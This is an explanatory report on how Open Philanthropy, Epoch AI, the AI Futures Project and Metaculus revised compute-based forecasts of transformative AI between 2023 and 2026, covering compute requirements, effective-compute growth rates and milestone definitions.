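# How forecasting groups revised their estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI, 2023 to 2026

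## What a compute-based AI forecast estimates

A compute-based forecast uses the computation needed to train a future AI system to estimate when that system will arrive. The forecaster estimates the amount needed and how fast the computation available to AI developers is growing, then calculates the year in which they will have enough. In an early example from 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared computers with the human brain and predicted human-level AI by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000, and both predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews these forecasts and finds that they hold up well compared with what most people at the time would probably have predicted.

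Between 2023 and 2026 four groups revised either estimates of this kind or the dates that readers set beside them:

- Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, as GiveWell (2017) records. Its researchers Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson wrote compute forecasts in 2020 and 2023, before the change of name that Coefficient Giving (2025) announced in November 2025.
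- Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and Epoch AI (2026) counted more than a hundred publications of its own for 2025. It programmed and ran Davidson's model for Open Philanthropy, as Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* explains, and later built one of its own, called GATE.
- The AI Futures Project is the group around Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 essay on the next five years of AI came largely true in the judgement of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and a new forecasting model that December.
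- Metaculus is a website where volunteers enter probabilities for future events and the site combines them into a community forecast. On general AI its community gives dates and no compute requirement, so a shift there comes without a stated cause.

### Units and the basic relation

Forecasters measure the compute used to train a model in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. (FLOP per second measures how fast hardware runs.) The training totals are so large that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would use three orders of magnitude more compute, or 1,000 times as much.

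Forecasters chose computation partly because they can measure it, whereas data and ideas have no standard unit. A lack of computing power also seems to be what holds AI back most. Epoch AI points out in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report that many methods of modern AI had existed for decades and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power.

Raw FLOP counts understate progress because algorithms improve too. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training computation by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a stated base year. If today's methods need a tenth of the computation that 2020 methods needed to reach the same result, each FLOP today counts as ten FLOP at 2020 efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) uses 2020 as its base year. A requirement of 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms is equivalent to 10³¹ FLOP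 with algorithms ten times as efficient, so a reader who missed the difference in base year would see a tenfold revision where there was none.

The compute requirement is the effective compute at which a forecaster assumes a model will reach a named milestone. Nobody has trained such a model, so forecasters cannot observe the requirement. They set it using an anchor, an observed quantity that stands in for the unknown one. Cotra and Davidson used the human brain as their anchor, and the AI Futures Project later used the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

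A compute-based forecast assumes that some amount of computation would have been enough for transformative AI even with the base year's algorithms, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of Cotra's report, doubted this. He expected a change of paradigm that could not be expressed as a gain in efficiency, much as the aeroplane went from out of reach in 1900 to ordinary engineering by 1920. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such change had come by 2026 and that progress had stayed measurable in effective FLOP. That is a fair answer for the years so far, but weaker evidence about the orders of magnitude that remain.

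Given a requirement, the date follows from a division:

> years to arrival = log(requirement ÷ present effective compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

With base-10 logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude of compute still needed and the denominator is the number developers gain each year, so the fraction gives the years remaining.

A forecast date depends on both the compute a milestone requires and the growth rate of effective compute, so a change in the date alone doesn't show which estimate changed. In a hypothetical case, the largest training run so far used 10²⁶ effective FLOP, the milestone needs 10³², and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.16. Crossing the remaining six orders of magnitude would take twelve years. If the forecaster decides that her requirement was a thousand times too high, only three orders of magnitude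 remain and the wait falls to six years. The wait also falls to six years if she keeps the original requirement but learns that effective compute is growing tenfold a year, roughly three times the original growth factor.

The two changes have different effects over longer distances. At the slower pace, the thousandfold cut shortens the wait by six years however far away the milestone is. Faster growth halves the wait, so over a distance of twelve orders of magnitude it would shorten the wait from 24 years to 12. Faster growth also makes disagreements about the requirement matter less, because an error of one order of magnitude shifts the forecast by two years at the slower pace and one year at the faster.

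### What a group can revise

A group can change its requirement, usually by choosing a new anchor or reading the old one differently. It can change its estimate of growth, which has several parts. Davidson writes effective compute in the largest training run as a product:

> effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The yearly growth factors are multiplied together. If, in one year, algorithms become twice as efficient, hardware gives 1.25 times as many FLOP per dollar and spending quadruples, effective compute grows tenfold. Spending cannot quadruple every year forever, and a forecaster who expects it to reach a ceiling (Davidson's is about 1% of world output) will expect effective compute to grow more slowly later than it would if current rates continued.

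The last part of the estimate to revise is feedback, the speedup that AI gives to AI research by doing part of the work. Because of this speedup, the growth factor rises as the milestone comes nearer, and dividing the distance by a fixed yearly growth rate no longer gives the date. The forecaster has to go year by year, adding up the orders of magnitude gained until they cover the distance. Davidson models the feedback by dividing research into tasks. Once AI can handle half of them, human researchers can put all their time into the other half, which at least doubles the work done in a year so long as the AI keeps pace. The speedup is limited because research also needs computation for experiments, which adding human or AI researchers does not supply.

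In the invented example, the first four orders of magnitude still take eight years, but AI assistance then raises the pace to one order of magnitude a year, so the last two take two years instead of four. Transformative AI arrives after ten years instead of twelve, even though the compute requirement and the present growth rate are unchanged.

A forecast's date can therefore change without a change in its estimate of the compute required. Davidson kept Cotra's whole distribution over the compute requirement but reached a median of 2043, ten years earlier than hers, because he allowed for higher spending, feedback, and the use of enormous computing power to run the finished systems. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective on Cotra's forecast likewise attributes its error mainly to her growth figures, especially the one for algorithms, and very little to her compute requirement.

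Forecasters also revise their estimates for reasons other than new evidence. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecast for full coding automation three to five years later, and attributed more of the shift to better modelling than to new evidence. Some forecasts appear to change only because time has passed. For example, "twelve years away" in 2023 and "nine years away" in 2026 both mean 2035.

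### Milestones that do not line up

The groups have also been forecasting different things.

| Milestone | Used by | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | Open Philanthropy | An effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution |
| Full automation | Open Philanthropy, Epoch AI | AI can do every task in the economy, or in AI research where a model specifies that (Davidson counts cognitive tasks) |
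| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Project, April 2025 | AI does any coding task of the best engineer at a leading company, much faster and more cheaply |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Project, December 2025 | A leading company would keep the AI in preference to all its human software engineers |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | AI does all of AI research, making human researchers unnecessary |
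| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI Futures Project | AI at least matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. In the AXRP podcast episode *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra agreed that such a definition leaves open what the program looks like or does, and thought this was an advantage for saying what one cares about. An automated coder, by contrast, could exist inside one company before the economy had changed at all. It might even be poor at deciding which experiments to run, so the AI Futures Project models this skill, which it calls "research taste", separately and tracks the superhuman AI researcher as a further stage.

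Milestones also differ in how efficiently the AI must use computing power. An automated coder may use 5% of its company's computing power to do what the human coders would do without AI, which is a looser requirement than the one for the superhuman coder. Comparing the old date for the superhuman coder with the new date for the automated coder therefore underestimates how far the forecast slipped, because the automated coder is an easier milestone.

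Davidson's test of full automation is stricter in another way. Firms must find it profitable to hand the tasks over, be able to do so within a year, and have enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who now does the work. For top-expert-dominating AI, the AI Futures Project requires a system that, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not all at the same time.

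Small differences in wording can shift a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. The number of years between milestones also varies with how strong a forecaster thinks the feedback will be. In April 2025, Lifland allowed one year between the superhuman coder and top-expert-dominating AI. By January 2026, he allowed about two and a half years between the automated coder and the same endpoint.

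When forecasters use the same milestone, the differences between their estimates reflect real disagreement about timing. In the 2023 discussion *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated when AI could automate 99% of the jobs that were fully remote that year. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

### Why one forecast can yield several years

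A forecaster can truthfully name more than one year for the same milestone. For example, she might give a 20% chance to arrival in 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% each to 2029 and 2030, and spread the other 45% thinly over the following decades. Her mode, the most likely single year, is 2027. Her median, the point by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2030. AI forecasts often have a peak in the near future and a long tail, which puts the mode before the median.

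A run with median parameters sets every input of a model to its median and produces a single date. That date may differ from the median of many simulations in which the inputs vary. Suppose AI has to meet two independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met by 2030. A run with both at their medians gives 2030, but the chance that both are met by then is only 25%, so the true median is later.

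The median of a model's simulations can also be lower than the result from its best-guess inputs. Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. His best-guess inputs gave five years, but the median of his simulations was three, partly because some combinations of inputs that would have produced a slow transition were impossible. A single uncertain input can also change the result a great deal. METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI can do, notes in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

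An all-things-considered forecast is the forecaster's own probability distribution after adjusting the model's output for what the model omits. In December 2025, Lifland's model run gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved that to mid-2032, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. For top-expert-dominating AI, his date was about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy. These adjustments are judgements, so other people cannot reproduce them by rerunning the model.

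The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that in the winter of 2025–26 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers compared the project's old modal year with the result of running its new model with median parameters. It says they also took that result to be Kokotajlo's view, although the website showed Lifland's parameters by default. The project admits that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. When medians are compared with medians, Kokotajlo's forecast for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035.

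## The compute requirement in Open Philanthropy's forecasts

Ajeya Cotra wrote most of Open Philanthropy's first compute forecast between May 2019 and July 2020. Her draft report, known as Bio Anchors, gives a wide distribution over the compute needed for transformative AI and a median arrival date near 2050. Cotra and Tom Davidson each later moved that date about ten years earlier. Cotra mostly lowered the compute requirement, while Davidson kept it and changed the rest of the model.

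### How Cotra set the requirement

Cotra made several estimates from biology and averaged them, giving more weight to the ones she found more plausible. Those with the most weight treat a transformative model as a neural network that does about as much computation as a human brain. She got from the brain to a training total in three steps:

1. She fixed the size of the model from estimates of the brain's computation. A standard median estimate, which Davidson cites in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
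2. She used scaling laws, the measured relations between a model's size, its training data and its performance, to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. Her median was about 22 trillion data points.
3. She multiplied by the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to work before it gets feedback it can learn from.

The third step can change the total by many orders of magnitude, because feedback can take less than a second when balancing a broom and months or years when running a company. In round numbers, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second times 2 × 10¹³ data points is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP if each data point takes one second. If each takes 10⁵ seconds, a little over a day, the total is 2 × 10³³ FLOP.

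Cotra used short, medium and long horizons. The short ones ran from one second to about 1,000 seconds, but her median across all horizons was several hours. She chose such a long median because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The obvious way to train that ability is to make the model master one unfamiliar skill after another, such as a hard video game or a new kind of mathematics, with each full attempt counting as a single data point.

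Her highest estimate, the evolution anchor, counts the computation done by all animal brains over evolutionary history, because evolution produced human intelligence.

Cotra gave an 80% chance that the methods of 2020, scaled up to a large but not astronomical amount of computation, would produce a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten places the middle of her distribution twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, or near 10³⁵ FLOP. The extreme anchors, which drew much comment, widened the range of the forecast but had little effect on the median because they largely cancel out. Keeping only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

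Her date is the year in which a developer could first afford the training run. A finished model might come somewhat later.

### Whether the brain is a guide at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that anchors of this kind are weak evidence about AI, because a machine that works differently from a brain could need far more computation or far less. He also argued that if existing methods would not produce transformative AI until the 2050s, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then. He therefore expected an earlier date than Cotra did, whether progress came from existing methods or new ones. Astral Codex Ten judges this reasoning basically right about the date, even though the new paradigm has yet to appear.

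Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors bound the date rather than pinpoint it. On this reading, the evolution anchor is an upper limit on the compute needed. If blind natural selection produced human intelligence with a certain amount of computation, engineers should need no more than that, and forecasters can say when that much will be available.

In *AI Timelines*, Ege Erdil recalled that the evolution anchor had looked to him like a solid upper bound until he noticed that it lacked an anthropic correction. Humans could only observe a history in which evolution had succeeded, so that history may have been unusually lucky, and a typical search might need much more compute. The correction turned out not to matter when he worked through the details, but he still used the episode as an example of what a forecaster can miss.

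Karnofsky's reply defends the report against much of Yudkowsky's criticism by treating its estimate as a ceiling. But a ceiling is compatible with early arrival, so it gives no reason to prefer 2050 to 2035. His defence therefore doesn't support readers who took the median as a best guess.

### Cotra's 2022 revision

Two years after finishing the report, Cotra published new dates. She expected them to be volatile.

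| Probability of transformative AI | Reached by, in 2020 | Reached by, in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

Her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which roughly triples the odds. For an update of that size to be justified, what she had seen and worked out since 2020 would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

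She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first three all lower the requirement.

The first was a change in the system she had in mind. In 2020 Cotra had pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most of machine-learning research would be enough, because AI that speeds up its own field would soon produce the rest. If human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that made the field ten times faster could build it in one. A model for one field can be smaller than a model for all of them, and it can probably learn from shorter tasks. Cotra kept her definition of transformative AI, but in 2022 she was estimating the compute for a system that is easier to build.

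Her second reason follows from the first. An AI that only has to speed up AI research may not need to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently, and the need for that ability had been her main argument for long horizons. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that anyone could train it with less compute than she had assumed, but she had decided that the first transformative models could do without it.

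Third, she gave explicit weight to a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Such a model has a horizon of about one second, while her old short-horizon anchor averaged about 32 seconds. The change lowers the compute requirement for that anchor by about one and a half orders of magnitude.

She had two further reasons to expect enough compute sooner. Her report had simply extrapolated the trends in spending, hardware and algorithms, but she now expected profitable AI products to draw more money into research, and early AI systems to do some of the research themselves. Carl Shulman had raised this point with her and Davidson had worked it out in detail, so her 2022 date and Davidson's 2023 date are not independent estimates. She also found that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar could buy in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. She had assumed that this amount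 would double every two and a half years, so the correction equals about eight years of falling hardware prices. The forecast moved by less than that because spending and algorithms were also adding to effective compute.

The other two came from watching AI systems. Deep learning had kept improving with scale instead of stalling, which made her somewhat more confident that an attainable amount of compute would be enough. Progress on some benchmarks had also beaten forecasters' predictions. She was unsure how much weight to give this, since an estimate based on the brain offers almost no basis for predicting next year's test scores.

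Some evidence pointed the other way, though Cotra thought it much weaker. She had expected more useful products from language models by then. The Chinchilla scaling result of 2022 also raised her compute estimate, because it implied that a model ten times larger needs ten times as much data, while her report had assumed about six times as much.

This last adjustment puzzled readers, because the Chinchilla paper had shown how to train a model to a given standard with less compute. Cotra fixed the size of the model at that of a brain, so using more data per parameter raised the compute requirement. If she had fixed the level of performance instead, the same evidence would have lowered it. Yudkowsky's complaint has some merit here, since a discovery that reduces the compute needed for AI should not push its arrival back.

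Other readers noticed that Cotra's yearly probabilities dropped sharply, from almost 4% between 2036 and 2040 to 1% in the decade after. She thought this was defensible because developers were raising their spending quickly from a low base, and each year of that growth brought many more possible compute requirements within reach. By the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars on a training run and could no longer keep multiplying that amount. If they had not met the compute requirement by then, progress towards it would slow down.

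Cotra did not say how many of the ten years came from each reason. A year later, in *AI Timelines*, she said her biggest adjustment was to treat language models with short-horizon training, plus tinkering, as the default route. Kokotajlo had assumed it was the speedup from automated research. She replied that the two were connected, because a forecaster who only needs AI to speed up AI research has less reason to think it must be trained on long tasks. Revising her view of that speedup therefore also lowered her compute requirement. Most of these changes came from new reasoning about what transformative AI has to do, and comparatively little came from measurements made after 2020.

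### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson built his 2023 model mainly to estimate how fast AI would improve as it approached human ability, but it also produces a date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives a median requirement of 10³⁶ FLOP for such a system with 2020 algorithms. According to his summary on Coefficient Giving's site, this means that experts in 2020 could have trained the system if they had had that much computation and two to five years to experiment with it and design a training run.

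To measure partial automation, the *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned while doing it in 2020. If 2% of all pay was for time spent answering email, email counts for 2%. Cognitive work includes the thinking inside physical jobs, such as a plumber's decision about which pipe to cut.

The effective compute gap is the difference in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of these tasks and AI that can do all of them. Davidson's median estimate was about three to four orders of magnitude. With a gap of four orders of magnitude, AI could do 20% of the tasks at 10³² effective FLOP. The gap could be wider because the economy contains a huge variety of tasks, AI suits some of them much better than others, and some kinds of AI need far more compute to train.

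The compute requirement for full automation limits how wide the gap between 20% and full automation can be. In early 2023 the largest training run had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Davidson thought AI was nowhere near automating 20% of tasks, so the 20% mark would take more compute than that run. The gap can therefore be up to eleven orders of magnitude if full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP, but no more than five if it needs only 3 × 10²⁹. This is one reason a lower requirement makes takeoff faster as well as earlier.

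The model then runs forward through time, repeating four steps:

1. Developers spend more, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so the effective compute in the largest training run grows.
2. That compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the stock of chips determines how many of them it takes over.
3. The automated tasks add labour to the economy and to research on hardware and software.
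4. The extra research raises effective compute faster in the next period.

Over the previous decade, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about one order of magnitude a year. Higher spending contributed half of that, better algorithms about 0.4 orders of magnitude and cheaper hardware about 0.1. At a constant pace, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take four years to close. Feedback shortens that time, while the ceiling on spending lengthens it. Physical bottlenecks also limit the wider economy. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical capital.

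For a given compute requirement, a faster takeoff counterintuitively means that transformative AI arrives later. If AI can do very little until shortly before it can do everything, people have to do most of the research leading up to that point without its help. When there is a wide gap between useful AI and AI that can do everything, useful AI arrives early and speeds up the remaining research.

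After the three years or so that Davidson's simulations allow for crossing the gap, significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. The median date for full automation is less clear. Astral Codex Ten gives 2043, against 2053 for Cotra's model, and other accounts give 2040. The two may come from different ways of running the model, but 2043 is the one to set beside Cotra's median. (A recalculation in 2025 with newer growth figures moved it to 2030.)

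In a comment on *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Kokotajlo reported running Davidson's model with a compute requirement of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, his own median when he wrote his 2021 scenario. Davidson, who took this term from Cotra, had set it six and a half orders of magnitude higher. With Kokotajlo's figure, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026.

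### The 2023 dialogue

In *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written exchange from November 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil discussed why their median forecasts for automating remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years away. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, began by saying that his estimate of the compute required was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. He had lost faith in the comparison with the brain, and he thought developers could do nearly all the training on short tasks.

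His arithmetic shows how much the second point matters. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100 trillion one-second predictions, then adds 100 million tasks that each last a million seconds, or about twelve days. Each part comes to 10¹⁴ seconds of experience, so adding the long tasks only doubles the compute. If every data point had to be that long, training would take a million times as much compute as the one-second predictions alone.

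By then Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo, and she said the right question was how many more GPT generations transformative AI would take. She still thought it would take a larger model than he did, because language models were poor at learning new things from the text they were given and behaved erratically on unusual or hostile inputs. She thought developers could work around both weaknesses with larger models and more labour. Kokotajlo could not imagine a gap of ten years and four orders of magnitude of compute between GPT-4 and an AI that worked like a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times the speed. Cotra could, because four orders of magnitude was less than two GPT generations and she had repeatedly overestimated how soon impressive laboratory results would become useful products.

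A modest difference in the compute requirement made a large difference to their dates because spending would soon become harder to increase. Developers could still scale up quickly by buying existing chips, but within three or four years a training run would cost tens of billions of dollars, and further growth would require more chip factories and data centres. Each further order of magnitude would then add years to the wait. Cotra gave about a 25% chance to AI that could replace remote workers before this slowdown, while Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not.

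They also disagreed about delays. Cotra and Erdil thought Kokotajlo left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than expected, even after allowing for the law. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans made of imagined steps, not to trends, and that nobody halves the slope of Moore's law to allow for optimism. He had applied Hofstadter's law to his shortest scenarios, where he could picture success in 2025 and doubled the wait to get 2027.

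Erdil doubted that a compute requirement was the right thing to estimate, so revising Cotra's figure would not have removed most of his disagreement with the other two. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would judge that a model like Davidson's had captured most of what mattered. If so, he would more or less share Cotra's dates. If not, he saw no other clear route to such AI and based his forecast on the long waits typical of technologies that nobody has a plan for. He gave a one-in-three chance to a wait of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance to more than 175. He also described a "median world", which he did not expect to be typical of the outcomes he found plausible. In it, training runs reach 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ FLOP within five to ten years and then run into supply limits, and the resulting systems are valuable but cannot replace people across the economy.

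Kokotajlo then proposed a scenario in stages and asked the others how likely they would consider AGI by 2027 after seeing each stage happen.

| Stage of the scenario | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before it begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| A popular general-purpose AI agent (late 2024) | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| Millions treat the agent as a co-worker, and reports claim doubled productivity at AI companies (late 2025) | 90% | 75% | 30% |
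| AI does nearly all the research at its developer (early 2026) | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Erdil's view shifted sharply at the last stage because he took it to mean that AI was doing almost all the work of running the company, which he could not imagine without AGI. He might hardly have changed his view if AI had automated the research but could not do the company's other jobs. Cotra expected that kind of lopsided system. She compared it to a grizzly bear with an instinct for catching salmon, because it would be superb at the coding it was trained for and slow to learn anything else. She thought such a system could still speed up AI research. Erdil thought much of what the economy still needed from AI was the ability to apply skills in unfamiliar settings. He said he would move substantially towards the others' views if he saw a system learn a new type of video game within an hour.

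### Cotra's estimates after 2023

By early 2025 Cotra's dates were substantially earlier. In a comment on *AI Timelines* she said they were close to those of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which were about halfway between her 2023 dates and Kokotajlo's. In a separate exchange with Greenblatt, her answers came to a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032. These dates are for a much weaker milestone than transformative AI, so comparing them with her 2020 model, which gave about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032, overstates her change of mind.

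This time her main reason was the measured performance of AI agents. Around the time of the dialogue, she had launched a funding programme at Open Philanthropy for tests of AI agents, with tasks that take experts between 15 minutes and a few hours. She expected agents to master the tests in two to three years. She also predicted that by the end of 2024 they would reliably complete moderately hard half-hour tasks but struggle with anything over an hour. But they were already completing self-contained programming tasks of several hours, and she now expected them to master the tests in a year to a year and a half. One commenter disputed the several-hour figure for cybersecurity, where the models in a recent government evaluation had failed almost every task that took people more than 40 minutes.

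Erdil also shortened his estimate, from 40 years to 30, pointing to AI companies' revenue in particular. He had imagined a company earning $30 billion a year after a decade, but on the trend at the time, one would reach that level in 2026. Kokotajlo kept his median at 2027.

Cotra weighed the benchmark results against one disappointment, the lack of an AI assistant that could book flights and do simple shopping well enough for her to use it. She had expected one before AI could handle coding tasks of more than an hour, but AI could already handle those tasks and there was still no such assistant. She said her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's if AI had achieved both.

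She gave no new compute requirement with any of this. On dates she now deferred heavily to engineers at METR and Redwood, who knew the conceptual arguments as well as she did and had far more practice with the systems. She later joined METR herself, and it is as METR's researcher that she appears in Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

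## Open Philanthropy's model recalculated with data to 2025

Anyone could change the inputs of Davidson's model on its website, so a forecaster with newer data could find out which terms had been wrong. John Crox, whom Astral Codex Ten credits with a 2025 recalculation, found effective compute growing about 12x a year, compared with about 2.5x under the model's original settings. He also cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 2 × 10³². Together, these changes moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2028. His overall estimate, the mean of several scenarios, was 2030.

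### Assumed and measured growth

Cotra gave her growth rates as doubling and halving times, which Hadshar lists for the years from 2025 in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. In Cotra's forecast, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, spending on the largest training run doubles every 2 to 2.5 years, and the compute needed for a fixed result halves every 2 to 3.5 years. A halving time of 2.5 years is a yearly factor of 2^(1/2.5), or about 1.3. The table shows her rates as yearly factors, beside Davidson's settings and the Epoch AI measurements that Crox used.

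| Yearly growth in | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Measured by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3x to 1.4x | 1.9x | 2.6x |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | slightly above 1x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Length of training runs | no term | no term | no separate figure |
| Algorithms | 1.2x to 1.4x | about 1.25x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.1x to 2.6x | about 2.5x | about 12x |

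Davidson's 1.9x combines three assumed annual growth rates: 3% for world output, 19% for the share of output spent on computing hardware, and 55% for the share of that hardware used for training.

Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 review of Cotra's report gives a different pair of totals, 3.6x assumed and 10.7x measured. Its measured total differs slightly from Crox's because Astral Codex Ten multiplies 3.6x for physical computation by 3.0x for algorithms, while Crox started from the lower end of Epoch AI's headline growth in training compute, 4x to 5x a year. Epoch AI's component figures, 2.6x for spending and 1.35x for hardware, multiply to only 3.5x, slightly below that headline range. Crox noted that the hardware figure depends on which years one measures.

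The assumed totals are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5x a year follows from the model's settings, and multiplying Cotra's inputs gives about the same rate. Astral Codex Ten's 3.6x would need physical computation to grow 2.8x a year. The review gives the same 3.6x for measured physical growth, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. However, Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which would raise her average for the early years. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6x a year and 30 years at 2.5x, compared with 12 and 11 years at the two measured rates.

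According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and on the price of computation. That seems right for Cotra's price term. She had assumed a billion-dollar training run in 2025, while Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February, cost about $400 million to train. She was nearer than the superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Their median forecast for the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, a figure Epoch AI's estimates had already passed in 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years after 2024. Hadshar found that putting their inputs into Cotra's model moved its median from 2050 to about 2090.

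Cotra and Davidson both left out the length of training runs. A developer can get more computation from the same chips by running them for longer, but this growth cannot continue indefinitely because a run that lasts years will finish with outdated chips and methods. According to Astral Codex Ten, leaving out run length was a reasonable simplification at the time.

Davidson knew that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, but the interactive model's settings assumed that growth would fall far below that rate and stay there until AI became useful enough to attract much more money. That slowdown did not happen, and removing it was part of the recalculation's correction.

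Newer figures support the same conclusion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts annual growth at about 5x in training compute for the most compute-intensive models and 2x to 6x in algorithmic efficiency. Their product is 10x to 30x, so Crox's 12x is near the bottom of the range.

### Why the algorithmic term was so low

The estimate of algorithmic progress had the largest error with either set of totals. Raising annual growth from 2.5x to 12x adds 0.68 orders of magnitude a year, of which 0.38 comes from algorithms and 0.30 from everything else. With Astral Codex Ten's totals, algorithms account for about three quarters of the increase. The error also compounds, so after five years the cumulative gain from progress at 3x a year is 65 times the gain at 1.3x.

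Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this part of her model than on the other three main parts. She relied mostly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who trained six image classifiers published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation needed had therefore halved every 16 months, which is a 1.7x gain in efficiency per year.

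She then slowed the rate further, to a halving every 2 to 3.5 years. Her reasons were sensible enough:

- Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score, and large groups of researchers can work directly on improving it. Nobody had a transformative model to improve, so progress towards one would have to come indirectly.
- A transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control.

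She added that the adjustment left a great deal of room for judgement and that some readers would want to adjust the other way. They would have been right to, but her adjustment accounts for only about 30% of the distance between 3x and 1.3x on a logarithmic scale. The other 70% comes from the image-classifier study. Had she used the study's figure unchanged, her forecast would still have been much too late.

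Astral Codex Ten attributes the study's low figure to researchers having already found most of the easy savings on an easy task, while the frontier of AI still left plenty of room. That can only be part of the explanation, because an Epoch AI analysis of December 2022, cited by Hadshar, also covered image classifiers and put the halving time at nine months, or 2.5x a year. Hernandez and Brown had six models and a fixed target from 2012, so their method could not detect savings that appear only at higher levels of performance.

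Some readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist remarked in passing that Cotra's algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that progress would be faster than she assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that she had used single values instead of distributions for algorithmic efficiency and the halving time of prices. According to Astral Codex Ten, distributions would have allowed a formal sensitivity analysis, which would have shown that these terms were crucial. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the present median.

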